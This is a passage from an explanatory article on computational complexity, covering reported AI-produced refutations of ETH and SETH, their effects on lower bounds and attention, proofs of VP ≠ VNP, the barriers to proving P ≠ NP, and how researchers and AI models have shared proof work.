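2. When z is 0, the second clause scores (1 − T)y. Only the two assignments with y = 1 count, and they contribute 2(1 − T).

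The total is therefore 5 − 2T, which equals the original count at T = 0. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in T, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the original count of 5.

For larger formulas the total is a curve instead of a straight line, so the algorithm needs more values of T, or more derivatives (the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on) at each value, to reconstruct it. It usually cannot cut every link between the groups. The remaining links pass through summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm tries every combination of summary values, and for each one it can again count the groups separately.

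Smaller groups need more summaries, and fewer values of T need more derivatives, which take a lot of computation. OpenAI's construction balances these demands with about √(log n) / (log log n)² groups. With a million variables and natural logarithms, that expression is only about 0.5, so there would be nothing to split. It reaches 2 when n has about 25,000 digits. Both figures ignore constant factors, but they show why the gain appears only when n is very large.

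This method gives a slightly weaker bound than the formula above. OpenAI proves the stronger bound in an appendix by combining small tables of numbers along a network.

Anthropic's algorithm also uses a network of K nodes. Each node holds a table, and each pair of nodes shares a string of bits on which their tables must agree. The algorithm rewrites many of these agreement tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, each easier to compute. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra round squares the number of nodes required and divides the exponent by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so ten extra rounds multiply log K by 1,024 and divide the exponent by 32, the square root of 1,024. This relation produces the √(log n) in the running time.

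### How large must a formula be?

When Aaronson heard of OpenAI's result, he described the running time as roughly exp(n/√(log n)). If this were the exact number of steps, with natural logarithms, the algorithm would beat an older one that takes 1.307^n steps only above about 1.1 million variables. If the number of steps were 2^(n/√(log n)) instead, the crossover would fall to about 800 variables. Because such a small change makes so much difference, the crossover for the real algorithm can't be estimated reliably without its actual constants.

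Aaronson's shorthand also leaves out the factor log log n, which the bound for general formulas includes. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula needs before that bound falls below the 2^n steps needed to try every assignment. The number is more than 10^32 if C is 2, about 10^126 if C is 3, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and about 10^3517 if C is 10.

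OpenAI's paper does not state C, so Dias and Lima traced the constants through the appendix. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Writing down that total would take about 125 megabytes, and a formula of that size would be too large to store anywhere.

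Majdoddin, who wrote his paper with help from Anthropic's Claude models, compared the proven bounds with the best older algorithms instead. His estimates include some improvements he made to Anthropic's method.

| Algorithm | Formulas with one clause per variable | All 3-SAT formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | 2^420 clauses | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |
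| OpenAI's appendix | 2^(44 billion) clauses | No estimate given |

In a separate calculation, Tulsyan also got 2^33,858. These sizes come from what the proofs guarantee, and algorithms sometimes run faster than their guarantees, but that doesn't help much here. Majdoddin cites an analysis by Szeider, which found that OpenAI's splitting method tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than about 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

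Two proofs limit how useful better versions could become. Majdoddin proves that, under his model of the computation required, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can bring any gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. Dias and Lima found a different obstacle in the basic version of OpenAI's splitting method. This version can cut a link only at a value of T where the weight of a variable in a clause, which is 1 at T = 0, becomes 0. That weight is a polynomial in T, so it can be zero at only a few values. They use this to prove that the basic version almost always takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. It therefore cannot lead to a polynomial-time algorithm, but their proof does not cover OpenAI's other methods.

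OpenAI was also cautious, saying in its announcement that practical improvements "will require significant further research", as quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

### Which problems become easier?

Some NP-complete problems can be translated into 3-SAT while increasing the number of variables by only a constant factor, so the new algorithms give subexponential methods for these problems too. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names vertex cover and independent set, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network with no links between them.

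The same paper found no such gain for problems whose solution must be connected. Suppose we want a small set of points that touches every link and also forms a single connected piece. A natural way to express connectedness is to record, for each chosen point, a neighbour that leads towards a common starting point. With n points, each record takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. Replacing n with n log n in n/√(log n) gives about n√(log n), which is larger than n, so the new algorithm would be slower than trying all 2^n sets.

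Majdoddin shows that Anthropic's method can also count, for every j, the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses. This refutes a related conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis of Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, about the time needed to satisfy as many clauses as possible when a formula has few clauses per variable.

### What happens to the lower bounds?

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said around 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

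Brunner and colleagues argue that most ETH-based results need only a small change. They replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. It rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.99), for example. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because n log log n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^0.99.

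Existing reductions then give almost the same lower bounds as before. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a network with n = s² points. An algorithm that solved the network problem in 2^(n^0.49) steps would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which SH rules out. The table gives three cases. In it, 2^o(n) means the exponent grows more slowly than n, and 0.99 and 0.49 stand for any fixed numbers below 1 and 1/2.

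| Problem | Running time that ETH ruled out | Running time that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover with n points | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^0.99) |
| Visiting all n points of a flat network once and returning to the start | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^0.49) |
| Choosing one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all are linked | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^0.99) |

The third row shows a lower bound that SH cannot recover. There are k^k, or 2^(k log k), ways to choose one point per row. Under ETH, no algorithm could do substantially better than trying them all, but SH leaves room for one that takes about 2^k steps. If k is 100, the two counts are 10^200 and about 10^30. Lokshtanov, with Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh, proved several lower bounds of this kind, so his concern about his own papers is compatible with Brunner and colleagues' more reassuring conclusion.

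SH is also unproven, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses that could replace it if it fails. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* starts from a different conjecture, which is in effect that no algorithm can find a clique of k members among n people in f(k) · n^c steps, for any function f and any fixed power c.

### Attention and the loss of SETH

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) fails along with ETH. Researchers had used SETH to argue that many problems solvable in about N² steps could not be solved much faster.

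The argument starts by dividing a formula's n variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Each of these half-assignments gets a list with one bit per clause, which is 1 if the half-assignment fails to satisfy the clause by itself. Two half-assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their lists have no 1 in the same position. A program that found such a pair in N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps. SETH ruled this out when clauses are long enough, but the new algorithms are faster than that for every fixed clause length once n is large enough.

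The same reasoning had an application to language models. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of a million tokens requires about half a trillion comparisons per layer. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Alman and Zhao Song asked whether a program could compute the result accurately without making nearly all of them. They considered n tokens whose vectors have about log n entries each, and found that the answer depends on the size of the numbers in those vectors:

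- If the numbers stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in only slightly more than n steps.
- If the numbers can be as large as a constant times √(log n), SETH implies that no algorithm can do this in n^(2−δ) steps for any fixed δ > 0.

The first result is an algorithm and remains valid. If either refutation is right, the second result no longer gives any reason to think that attention needs nearly n² steps.

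This does not produce a faster way to compute attention. The reduction turns satisfiability into attention, so a fast attention algorithm would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but not the other way round. Someone would still have to find a faster method, or a new argument that none exists. Developers already reduce the computation by restricting some layers to part of the text. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns close approximations to full attention on the hardest inputs.

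Some other SETH-based bounds can rest on a different hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues point out is still open. The hypothesis is that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves every formula with n variables and m clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a fixed power of m. The argument with two half-assignments works for these formulas too, as long as the lists may be fairly long. The known proof for edit distance also works under this hypothesis, so there is still a reason to think edit distance takes about n² steps on strings of length n.

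Alman and Song's lower bound for attention is harder to preserve this way because its proof needs vectors with only about log n entries. To get such short vectors, researchers first reduce the formula to a small number of clauses per variable, and the standard method works only when clause length is fixed.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

On 5 October, three weeks before the ETH announcements, Alman and Vassilevska Williams posted a preprint with faster algorithms for two other well-known problems. According to Aaronson, the crucial idea came from an Anthropic model. The company paid the two researchers to write up the work so that people could follow it.

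The preprint claims to solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². It also claims to solve all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), finding the shortest distance between every pair of n points in a network, in about n^2.9995 steps. The usual method takes about n³ steps because it checks, for every pair, whether each third point offers a shortcut. Researchers had conjectured for decades that the exponents 2 and 3 could not be lowered.

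The improvements are tiny for inputs of any realistic size. If constant factors stayed the same, the new 3SUM method would save about 1.1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, and the new APSP method would save about 0.7% for a network of a million points. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10^376 numbers for 3SUM and a network of about 10^602 points for APSP. The new methods probably have larger constants, which would remove even these savings.

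For theory, a small reduction in the exponent matters more. Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed in 2010 that if APSP or any of several other problems has an algorithm with an exponent below 3, they all do. One of these problems is to determine whether a network with positive and negative distances contains three points whose distances add up to less than zero. Unlike in the case of attention, the reductions here run in both directions, so a faster APSP algorithm also speeds up the other problems.

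A mistake in the refutation of ETH would not affect the results for 3SUM and APSP, or vice versa.

### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

On 24 November OpenAI claimed faster methods for two of the most common calculations in computing. One was a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices with an exponent of exactly 2.25, compared with about 2.25 in its October release. This would be a new record, but it would not break a believed limit, because many researchers expect the exponent to fall eventually to 2.

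For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, a thousandfold gain unless the faster method has a constant factor large enough to cancel it. Such a gain would matter for AI because neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices. In 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found a method with an exponent below 2.38, but programmers have never adopted it because it is faster than simpler methods only for enormous matrices.

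The exponent is also an incomplete measure of speed. By convention it is based on a count of additions and multiplications, each treated as one step however many digits the numbers have. It leaves out rounding errors and the time a computer spends moving data in and out of memory. AI chips contain circuits designed for the schoolbook method on small blocks, so a method with fewer multiplications could still run more slowly on them.

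The Fourier transform converts n measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of n frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n steps, and researchers had found no method whose running time grows more slowly. In October, OpenAI claimed a method whose running time grows like n(log n)^0.9999999999999. If the constant factors were equal, this would save about three steps in every ten trillion for a million measurements. The method claimed in November would take about n√(log n) steps, which for the same signal would reduce the factor multiplying n from about 20 to about 4.5.

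This limit also depends on the model of computation. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that a method restricted to additions and multiplications by constants of limited size needs on the order of n log n steps to compute the usual form of the transform. Any faster method must therefore multiply by constants that grow with n, or use other operations. Large constants can magnify rounding errors, so a method that uses them may need more digits of precision, which takes extra time on a real computer.

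Aaronson wrote on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results and that he did not expect anyone to use the new Fourier transform soon. He thought some practical uses would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas behind the proofs.

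## Can AI prove that the remaining limits are real?

AI systems can probably prove that some of the remaining limits are real. In November 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI each produced a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved P ≠ NP itself, and specialists disagree about whether a proof is near. Three known barriers rule out many of the methods people have tried, and they apply equally to proofs by AI.

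### Why lower bounds are hard to prove

One good algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, but showing that it is hard means excluding every algorithm, including ones that seem unrelated to it. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow repeats an example from Gasarch about a network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that a computer can quickly calculate from the table of links. A proof of P ≠ NP has to exclude infinitely many strange possibilities, including the false idea that a network contains a clique of k members whenever two eigenvalues at prime-numbered positions in the list differ by more than 1/k.

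A commenter on Fortnow's post objects that Turing's short argument also excluded infinitely many algorithms. But that argument sets no limit on how long Contrary can run. With a time limit, the same trick gives the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems take longer than the limit. Nobody has shown that 3-SAT is one of them. According to Fortnow, the only known way to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general is to simulate them.

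Another way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits. Researchers are far from showing this. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) report in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* that the best proven lower bound for any function in P is about 3.5n gates for n input bits. No one has ruled out the possibility that every problem in NP has circuits whose size grows only in proportion to the input.

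### Three barriers

The oldest barrier is relativization. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question about some fixed problem in one step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem remains valid if every program has access to the same oracle, because a program that simulates another can pass on its questions to the oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no proof that works with every oracle can settle P versus NP, because the answer depends on the oracle. With an oracle for one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, P and NP are equal. They differ with another oracle, which recognises at most one secret string of each length. The problem that separates them is to determine whether there is a secret string of length n. Anyone who knows the string can check it with one question, but a program has to search for it. For a 100-bit string, a million questions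 give a chance of about 1 in 10^24 of finding it.

The second barrier, natural proofs, concerns circuits. Many proofs that a function needs large circuits rely on a property that functions with small circuits lack. For example, if someone fixes most of the inputs to a small constant-depth circuit at random, its output usually stops depending on the rest. The parity of a string still depends on every unfixed input, so these circuits can't compute it. Most random functions also have the property, and a computer can test for it in reasonable time from a complete table of the function's values. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that such a property cannot work against general polynomial-size circuits if strong ciphers exist. A strong cipher has small circuits, but no feasible test can tell it apart from a random function, and the property would provide such a test. So if cryptography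 is as secure as most researchers believe, proofs of this kind cannot show that P ≠ NP.

Algebrization extends the first barrier to methods that turn logic into algebra. As in OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, the clause "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. At x = 2 and y = 3 this gives −1, which has no logical meaning, but values like this can expose errors in a claimed calculation. In 1990 Adi Shamir used this idea to prove a theorem about PSPACE that fails with some oracles, so algebraic methods can overcome the relativization barrier. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson gave programs a stronger oracle that also answers questions about an algebraic version of its problem. Theorems like Shamir's hold with these stronger oracles, but some such oracles make P and NP equal and others separate them.

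Ryan Williams avoided all three barriers in 2010 when he used a fast algorithm to prove a lower bound for a restricted kind of constant-depth circuit. Suppose every problem in a large class had small circuits of this kind. A program could then guess a circuit that describes a long computation and check it with a fast satisfiability algorithm. If this took less time than the time hierarchy theorem allows, the small circuits could not exist.

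Chukhin and colleagues note that the algorithm behind OpenAI's refutation of ETH gives a new lower bound in the same way. It shows that some problem that takes exponential time even with an oracle for NP needs circuits of about n√(log n) gates for infinitely many input lengths. For a million input bits, √(log n) is only about 4.5, but nobody had proved any bound for this class that grows faster than n. These methods are still far from proving P ≠ NP. Michael Sipser, who worked on that problem for years in the 1980s, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no road map" for solving it.

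### Is finding proofs too hard for AI?

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that a more general obstacle limits AI in all of mathematics. They define proof discovery as determining whether a given statement follows from a fixed set of axioms. In outline, their argument is:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
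2. Computability and complexity theory accurately measure how difficult this is.
3. By that measure it is very difficult. No program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, and even with a limit on the proof's length the problem is NP-complete.
4. Settling open questions will therefore remain inherently difficult for computers, as it is for people, whatever advances AI brings.

Dean and Naibo examine three successes that might seem to contradict this. In 1996 a theorem prover settled the Robbins problem, the question of whether a short list of equations captures the rules of Boolean logic. In 2016 a SAT solver showed that if every positive whole number is given one of two colours, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² must have the same colour. Later, researchers used a language model to find larger cap sets, collections of points with no three in a line. Dean and Naibo describe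 all three as brute-force search, and the results as statements of low logical complexity. Such a statement can be proved by finding a single finite object that a program can check.

Events since 2024 have weakened the argument. Dean and Naibo's examples of open questions included the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and AI companies have now announced proofs about both. VP ≠ VNP doesn't have low logical complexity either. It means that every polynomial limit on circuit size is too low for some size of input, which no single example can establish. But a formal proof is finite and a program can check it, so a search can in principle find a proof of any theorem that has one, however complicated the theorem's logical form.

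"Brute force" is also a poor description of the recent work. OpenAI reports that its agents reached the Navier–Stokes result about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that the Lean proof took another 17 hours. The agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems they tried. That is a lot of searching, but it is tiny compared with the 2^1000 possible strings of 1,000 bits, and the written proof is far longer than that, at 166 pages. The agents could not have succeeded without good guesses about where to look. If "brute force" includes any trying of ideas and rejecting the ones that fail, it also covers much of what mathematicians do.

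The second premise has the same weakness as other arguments from worst-case complexity. It concerns the difficulty of proving arbitrary statements, whereas mathematicians choose questions that seem interesting and often have useful structure. The first premise is incomplete too, because mathematicians who want to understand a result need more than a proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof to be technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought that it could help his field after "some serious re-writing".

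Dean and Naibo are right that no program will settle every mathematical question, and OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October. But we can't tell from either fact how many important open questions AI will settle.

### How people and AI have divided the work

In one of the earliest of these complexity results, AI searched for small objects and people proved that the objects had large consequences. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that build candidate objects. Another program scores each candidate, and the model uses the scores to guide its next rewrite.

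The goal was to show that certain problems are hard even to approximate. The proofs start from systems of equations for which Håstad had already proved this, and represent each equation with a small network called a gadget. In the proof for the travelling salesman problem, a tour can take a short route through a gadget only if its equation holds. The more length a violated equation adds, relative to the whole tour, the stronger the theorem.

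AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 12 points and 20 links. The researchers used it to show that guaranteeing a tour less than 111/110 times the shortest length is NP-hard, even when a detour is never shorter than a direct trip. This raised the proven limit from about 0.86% above the shortest length to 0.91%. The first explicit limit, from 1999, was about 0.02%. The best polynomial-time algorithm known in 2025 could only guarantee a tour within slightly less than 50% of the shortest length, so most of the gap remained.

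Nagda and colleagues obtained a similar result for dividing a network's points into four groups so that as many links as possible join different groups. They showed that guaranteeing more than 98.7% of the best possible number is NP-hard, lowering the previous threshold of 98.83%. Checking each gadget was slow because it had 19 variables with four values each, giving about 275 billion combinations. AlphaEvolve also wrote a checker about 10,000 times faster, but the researchers verified the final gadget with the simple, slow method. They had also devised the general arguments that turn a finite gadget into a theorem about networks of every size. This division of labour fits Dean and Naibo's description of AI as a search tool.

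In September 2025, a general-purpose model supplied an idea for a proof about QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, as Aaronson (2025) describes in *The QMA Singularity*. A quantum checker may reject a valid solution with a small probability. Freek Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had shown how to reduce this probability to 1/exp(exp(n)) while treating the checker as a black box, and Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no black-box method could reduce it further.

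The researchers needed to show that the largest eigenvalue of a changing matrix could not stay extremely close to 1 for long. Aaronson asked the model GPT-5 Thinking, which first gave a plausible but wrong answer. He explained the mistake, and within half an hour of such exchanges it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) for every eigenvalue λ. An eigenvalue of 0.999999 contributes a million to this sum, so the sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue gets close to 1, and it has a form they could analyse.

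The model saved time on one step of a proof that people had planned, and Aaronson thought that he and Witteveen would have found the step themselves in a week or two. Readers pointed out that the function was familiar in other fields, and one of them, Phillip Harris, proposed a simpler one.

By September 2026 a model could find a complete proof. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (Korten, 2026) concerns the theorem that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size to compute parity. Researchers had proved this in the 1980s by working from a circuit's inputs towards its output. Proofs that worked from the output towards the inputs had covered only circuits up to depth 4, but this approach might help prove lower bounds for stronger circuits.

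Korten's paper treats the problem as a game. Alice has a string with an even number of 1s, and Bob has one with an odd number. They exchange short messages to find a position where the strings differ. A small circuit of depth d would give them a method that always works in d rounds, so the proof describes an opponent who keeps choosing inputs that Alice and Bob cannot yet tell apart. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the first such proof for every depth without human help. People and AI then took turns, as the table shows for circuits of depth 10. At each stage, the circuit's size grows exponentially in the power of n shown, ignoring constant factors.

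| Stage | Power of n | Who found the main new argument |
|---|---|---|
| First proof | n^(1/55) | GPT-6 Astra |
| Improved proof | n^(1/18) | Korten |
| Final proof, essentially the best possible | n^(1/9) | GPT-6 Astra, after Korten identified the missing lemma and suggested an approach |

Korten published a weaker version of the first bound to simplify its proof, rewrote the machine's arguments so people could follow them, and took responsibility for the whole text.

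*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), another November paper, proves that these constant-depth circuits need n^(ck) gates to find cliques of k members among n people, where c is a constant that depends on the depth. The bound holds even for fairly large cliques. Chukhin used AI tools "substantially". He argues that such results are more valuable now that ETH and other conjectures have been refuted, because they need no unproven assumption. But they apply only to a weak kind of circuit.

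Researchers soon considered AI assistance ordinary. In November, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that one kind of quantum proof system needs only two messages to reach its full power. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), Aaronson said that as recently as 2025 this would have been one of the year's top complexity results, but now he had to remind himself that it had happened.

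### The determinant and the permanent

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern the determinant and the permanent, two calculations that look almost the same. For a table of numbers with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger square table, both calculations use every possible way to choose one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and multiply the chosen numbers together. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. A 13-by-13 table has more than six billion products.

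The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. Take a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second changes the second row to (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2. A computer can use such subtractions to create zeros below the diagonal, which leaves only one product to compute. This takes about n³ steps for an n-by-n table. No one has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

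The permanent can count solutions. If each row of a matrix represents an applicant, each column represents a job, and an entry is 1 if that applicant can do that job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give each applicant a different suitable job.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant placed the determinant in a class called VP and the permanent in a class called VNP. VP contains families of polynomials of moderate degree that polynomial-size circuits can compute using addition and multiplication. A polynomial in VNP is a sum over exponentially many settings of 0s and 1s, where each term is easy to compute. In ordinary arithmetic the permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP, so VP ≠ VNP if and only if the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

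### Two proofs on one day

Anthropic published its proof on 23 November 2026, about six hours before OpenAI, according to RBC-Ukraine. The paper, which is about 70 pages long and names Claude as its only author, claims that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that the paper makes the same claim, in every number system that mathematicians call a field, for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which has a term for each round trip through n points. The second claim matters because in fields where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

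The claimed bound is a large advance. Before these proofs, the best general lower bound for such a polynomial with t variables was proportional to t log t, according to Chukhin and colleagues. For a 100-by-100 table, which has 10,000 variables, that bound is only about 130,000 operations, up to a constant factor. The new bound grows faster than any polynomial, but this is weaker than exponential growth, and the result alone does not show that computing a 100-by-100 permanent is infeasible.

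Root.cz traces several of the November results to a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have three or more dimensions. A small example shows how geometry can give a lower bound. An expression of the form ax² + bxy + cy² is the square of a simpler expression only if b² − 4ac = 0. For x² + y² this quantity is −4, which proves that x² + y² is not a square without a search through possible squares. A similar proof for circuits would need a quantity that is zero for every polynomial with a small circuit but not for the permanent. The proof would also rule out small circuits that approximate the permanent ever more closely, because a quantity like b² − 4ac that is zero for every approximation is also zero in the limit. Anthropic claims that its bound covers approximating circuits too, which is consistent with a geometric method.

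The algebraic counterpart of the natural proofs barrier is less firmly established. It would apply if no quantity that separates the polynomials in VP from harder ones were easy to compute. Ramya, Saptharishi and Tengse showed that easily computed quantities of this kind exist for the polynomials in VP whose coefficients stay within certain limits. The known barrier therefore left more room for a proof of VP ≠ VNP than the Boolean barrier leaves for a proof of P ≠ NP.

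Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines, and three independently written checkers accepted it, according to Root.cz. As with ETH, someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. This should be easier here, since an arithmetic circuit is a finite list of additions and multiplications and can be defined without a full model of a computer's running time. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Root.cz found no public record of a comprehensive independent review.

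Specialists quoted by RBC-Ukraine were impressed but cautious. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented and said researchers would need time to study the proofs and see where else the methods apply. The machine checks and the differences between the two proofs make a simple error unlikely, so VP ≠ VNP has probably been proved.

Earlier in November, Chukhin and colleagues proved that either some problem in an exponential-time counterpart of NP needs circuits of almost the maximum size, or a version of VP ≠ VNP is true. If the AI proofs are correct, they imply the second possibility. The theorem would still be correct, but it would no longer help researchers show that the first is true.

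### Why P ≠ NP does not follow

Arithmetic circuits can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also read the digits of a number, compare two numbers and choose its next step based on the result. A proof that addition and multiplication alone cannot solve a problem quickly therefore does not rule out a fast program that uses these other operations.

The permanent also counts solutions rather than finding one. In the example with applicants and jobs, a fast algorithm can determine whether everyone can be given a suitable job, but counting all the ways to do so seems hard. Extending the lower bound for the permanent to every kind of program would show that counting is hard, but finding a solution to an NP problem might still be easy.

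The known implication goes the other way. Chukhin and colleagues cite a proof that if a version of VP equalled VNP, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits. Anyone who believed that some NP problems lack such circuits therefore already had to believe this version of VP ≠ VNP. The new proofs confirm that consequence, but they don't show that any NP problem lacks such circuits.

### How close is a proof of P ≠ NP?

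In June 2026 Fortnow wrote that he did not expect people, machines or both together to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. One reason was the "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved by then and the Millennium Problems. Another was that complexity theory is awkward to formalise. He could not get an AI to write a complete Lean proof that swapping the yes and no answers of a problem in P gives another problem in P, let alone a proof of the PCP theorem, on which many results about approximation depend.

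Both reasons soon weakened. AI companies have announced solutions to two Millennium Problems, and OpenAI published a Lean version of its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. That conjecture implies the PCP theorem, so a complete formal proof of it would go beyond the example Fortnow had dismissed.

Fortnow's main reason was that nobody has a workable approach, and that reason still holds. He suggested two problems as tests of progress, both of which should be far easier than P ≠ NP. One is to show that ordinary algorithms can solve, in less than exponential time, every problem that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The other is to show that no algorithm can solve satisfiability in about n² steps. Aaronson noted that OpenAI's October release included neither a proof of P ≠ NP nor a proof that randomness gives no advantage in polynomial time, "surely not for lack of trying".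 Fortnow still considered P versus NP far out of reach on 24 November, the day after the algebraic proofs appeared.

By then Aaronson had become more optimistic, writing, according to Root.cz, that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. His confidence that P ≠ NP is true, which is a separate question, rose by only one percentage point after the same results. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford took a middle position, telling RBC-Ukraine that the proofs could bring a solution to P versus NP closer but that solving it would probably require new approaches.

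The disagreement depends largely on whether the success in algebra will carry over to ordinary computation. Until November, lower bounds for arithmetic circuits were almost as weak as those for Boolean circuits, and then two proofs raised them directly to superpolynomial bounds. So the weakness of today's Boolean bounds is not strong evidence that a proof of P ≠ NP is decades away. But Boolean circuits lack much of the algebraic structure that geometric proofs can use, and the natural proofs barrier is stronger for them. Until someone shows how to get past that barrier, Fortnow's view has more support. Extracting usable ideas from the algebraic proofs may also take a long time. The Romanian report *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* suggests that fully understanding the recent proofs could take years.

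### What a proof would change for AI

A proof that P ≠ NP would have little immediate effect on AI systems, because their developers already work as if P ≠ NP. But it would turn many conditional results into theorems. For example, it would establish that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within 0.9% of the shortest, or determine for every neural network whether some input makes it produce a dangerous output. It would not show that typical cases are hard, or that any particular cipher is secure.

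P ≠ NP could be true even if satisfiability has a practical algorithm. An algorithm that takes n^(log log n) steps is not polynomial, because the exponent keeps growing with n. But with logarithms to base 2, the exponent is only about 3.3 when n is 1,000, so the algorithm would take about nine billion steps, or nine seconds on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. To rule out a practical algorithm, a proof would have to give a specific lower bound much stronger than P ≠ NP requires. The methods used in a proof might therefore matter more to AI than the fact that P ≠ NP.

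A proof that P = NP might not come with a fast algorithm, and it would matter much less without one. Suppose the proof gives an algorithm that takes n^100 steps for a formula with n variables. With ten variables it needs 10^100 steps, while trying every assignment takes only 1,024. It becomes faster at about 1,000 variables, where both methods need around 10^300 steps, so it would not let an AI solve any formula it couldn't already solve.

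People or AI systems might then improve the algorithm. The primality test from 2002 at first took about n^12 steps for a number with n digits, and within a few years mathematicians had reduced this to about n^6. For 1,000 digits, that reduces 10^36 steps to 10^18. Programs still usually test large numbers for primality with older randomised methods, which are much faster. A slow algorithm for satisfiability might not improve enough to be useful. In principle, one could use it to search for a faster version of itself, but that search would also be too slow to run.

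Even a slow algorithm would mean that cryptographers could no longer hope that breaking a cipher takes more than polynomial time. They would have to rely on a large exponent or constant factor instead. They already use concrete estimates of running time to choose key lengths, so ciphers would not fail immediately. But they would need to know whether the algorithm could be improved, and AI companies could use many models to work on that question.

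If an AI proved P = NP by finding an algorithm that was fast in practice, it could use the algorithm to find short proofs, design small circuits and break most codes. Anyone could test the algorithm without understanding the proof, by running it on numbers that nobody has managed to factor and multiplying its answers to check them. A proof of P ≠ NP could not be tested this way, so confidence in it would depend on proof checkers and on experts who had confirmed what the formal statement means.

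## Is preparing for AI like preparing for an open problem to be solved?

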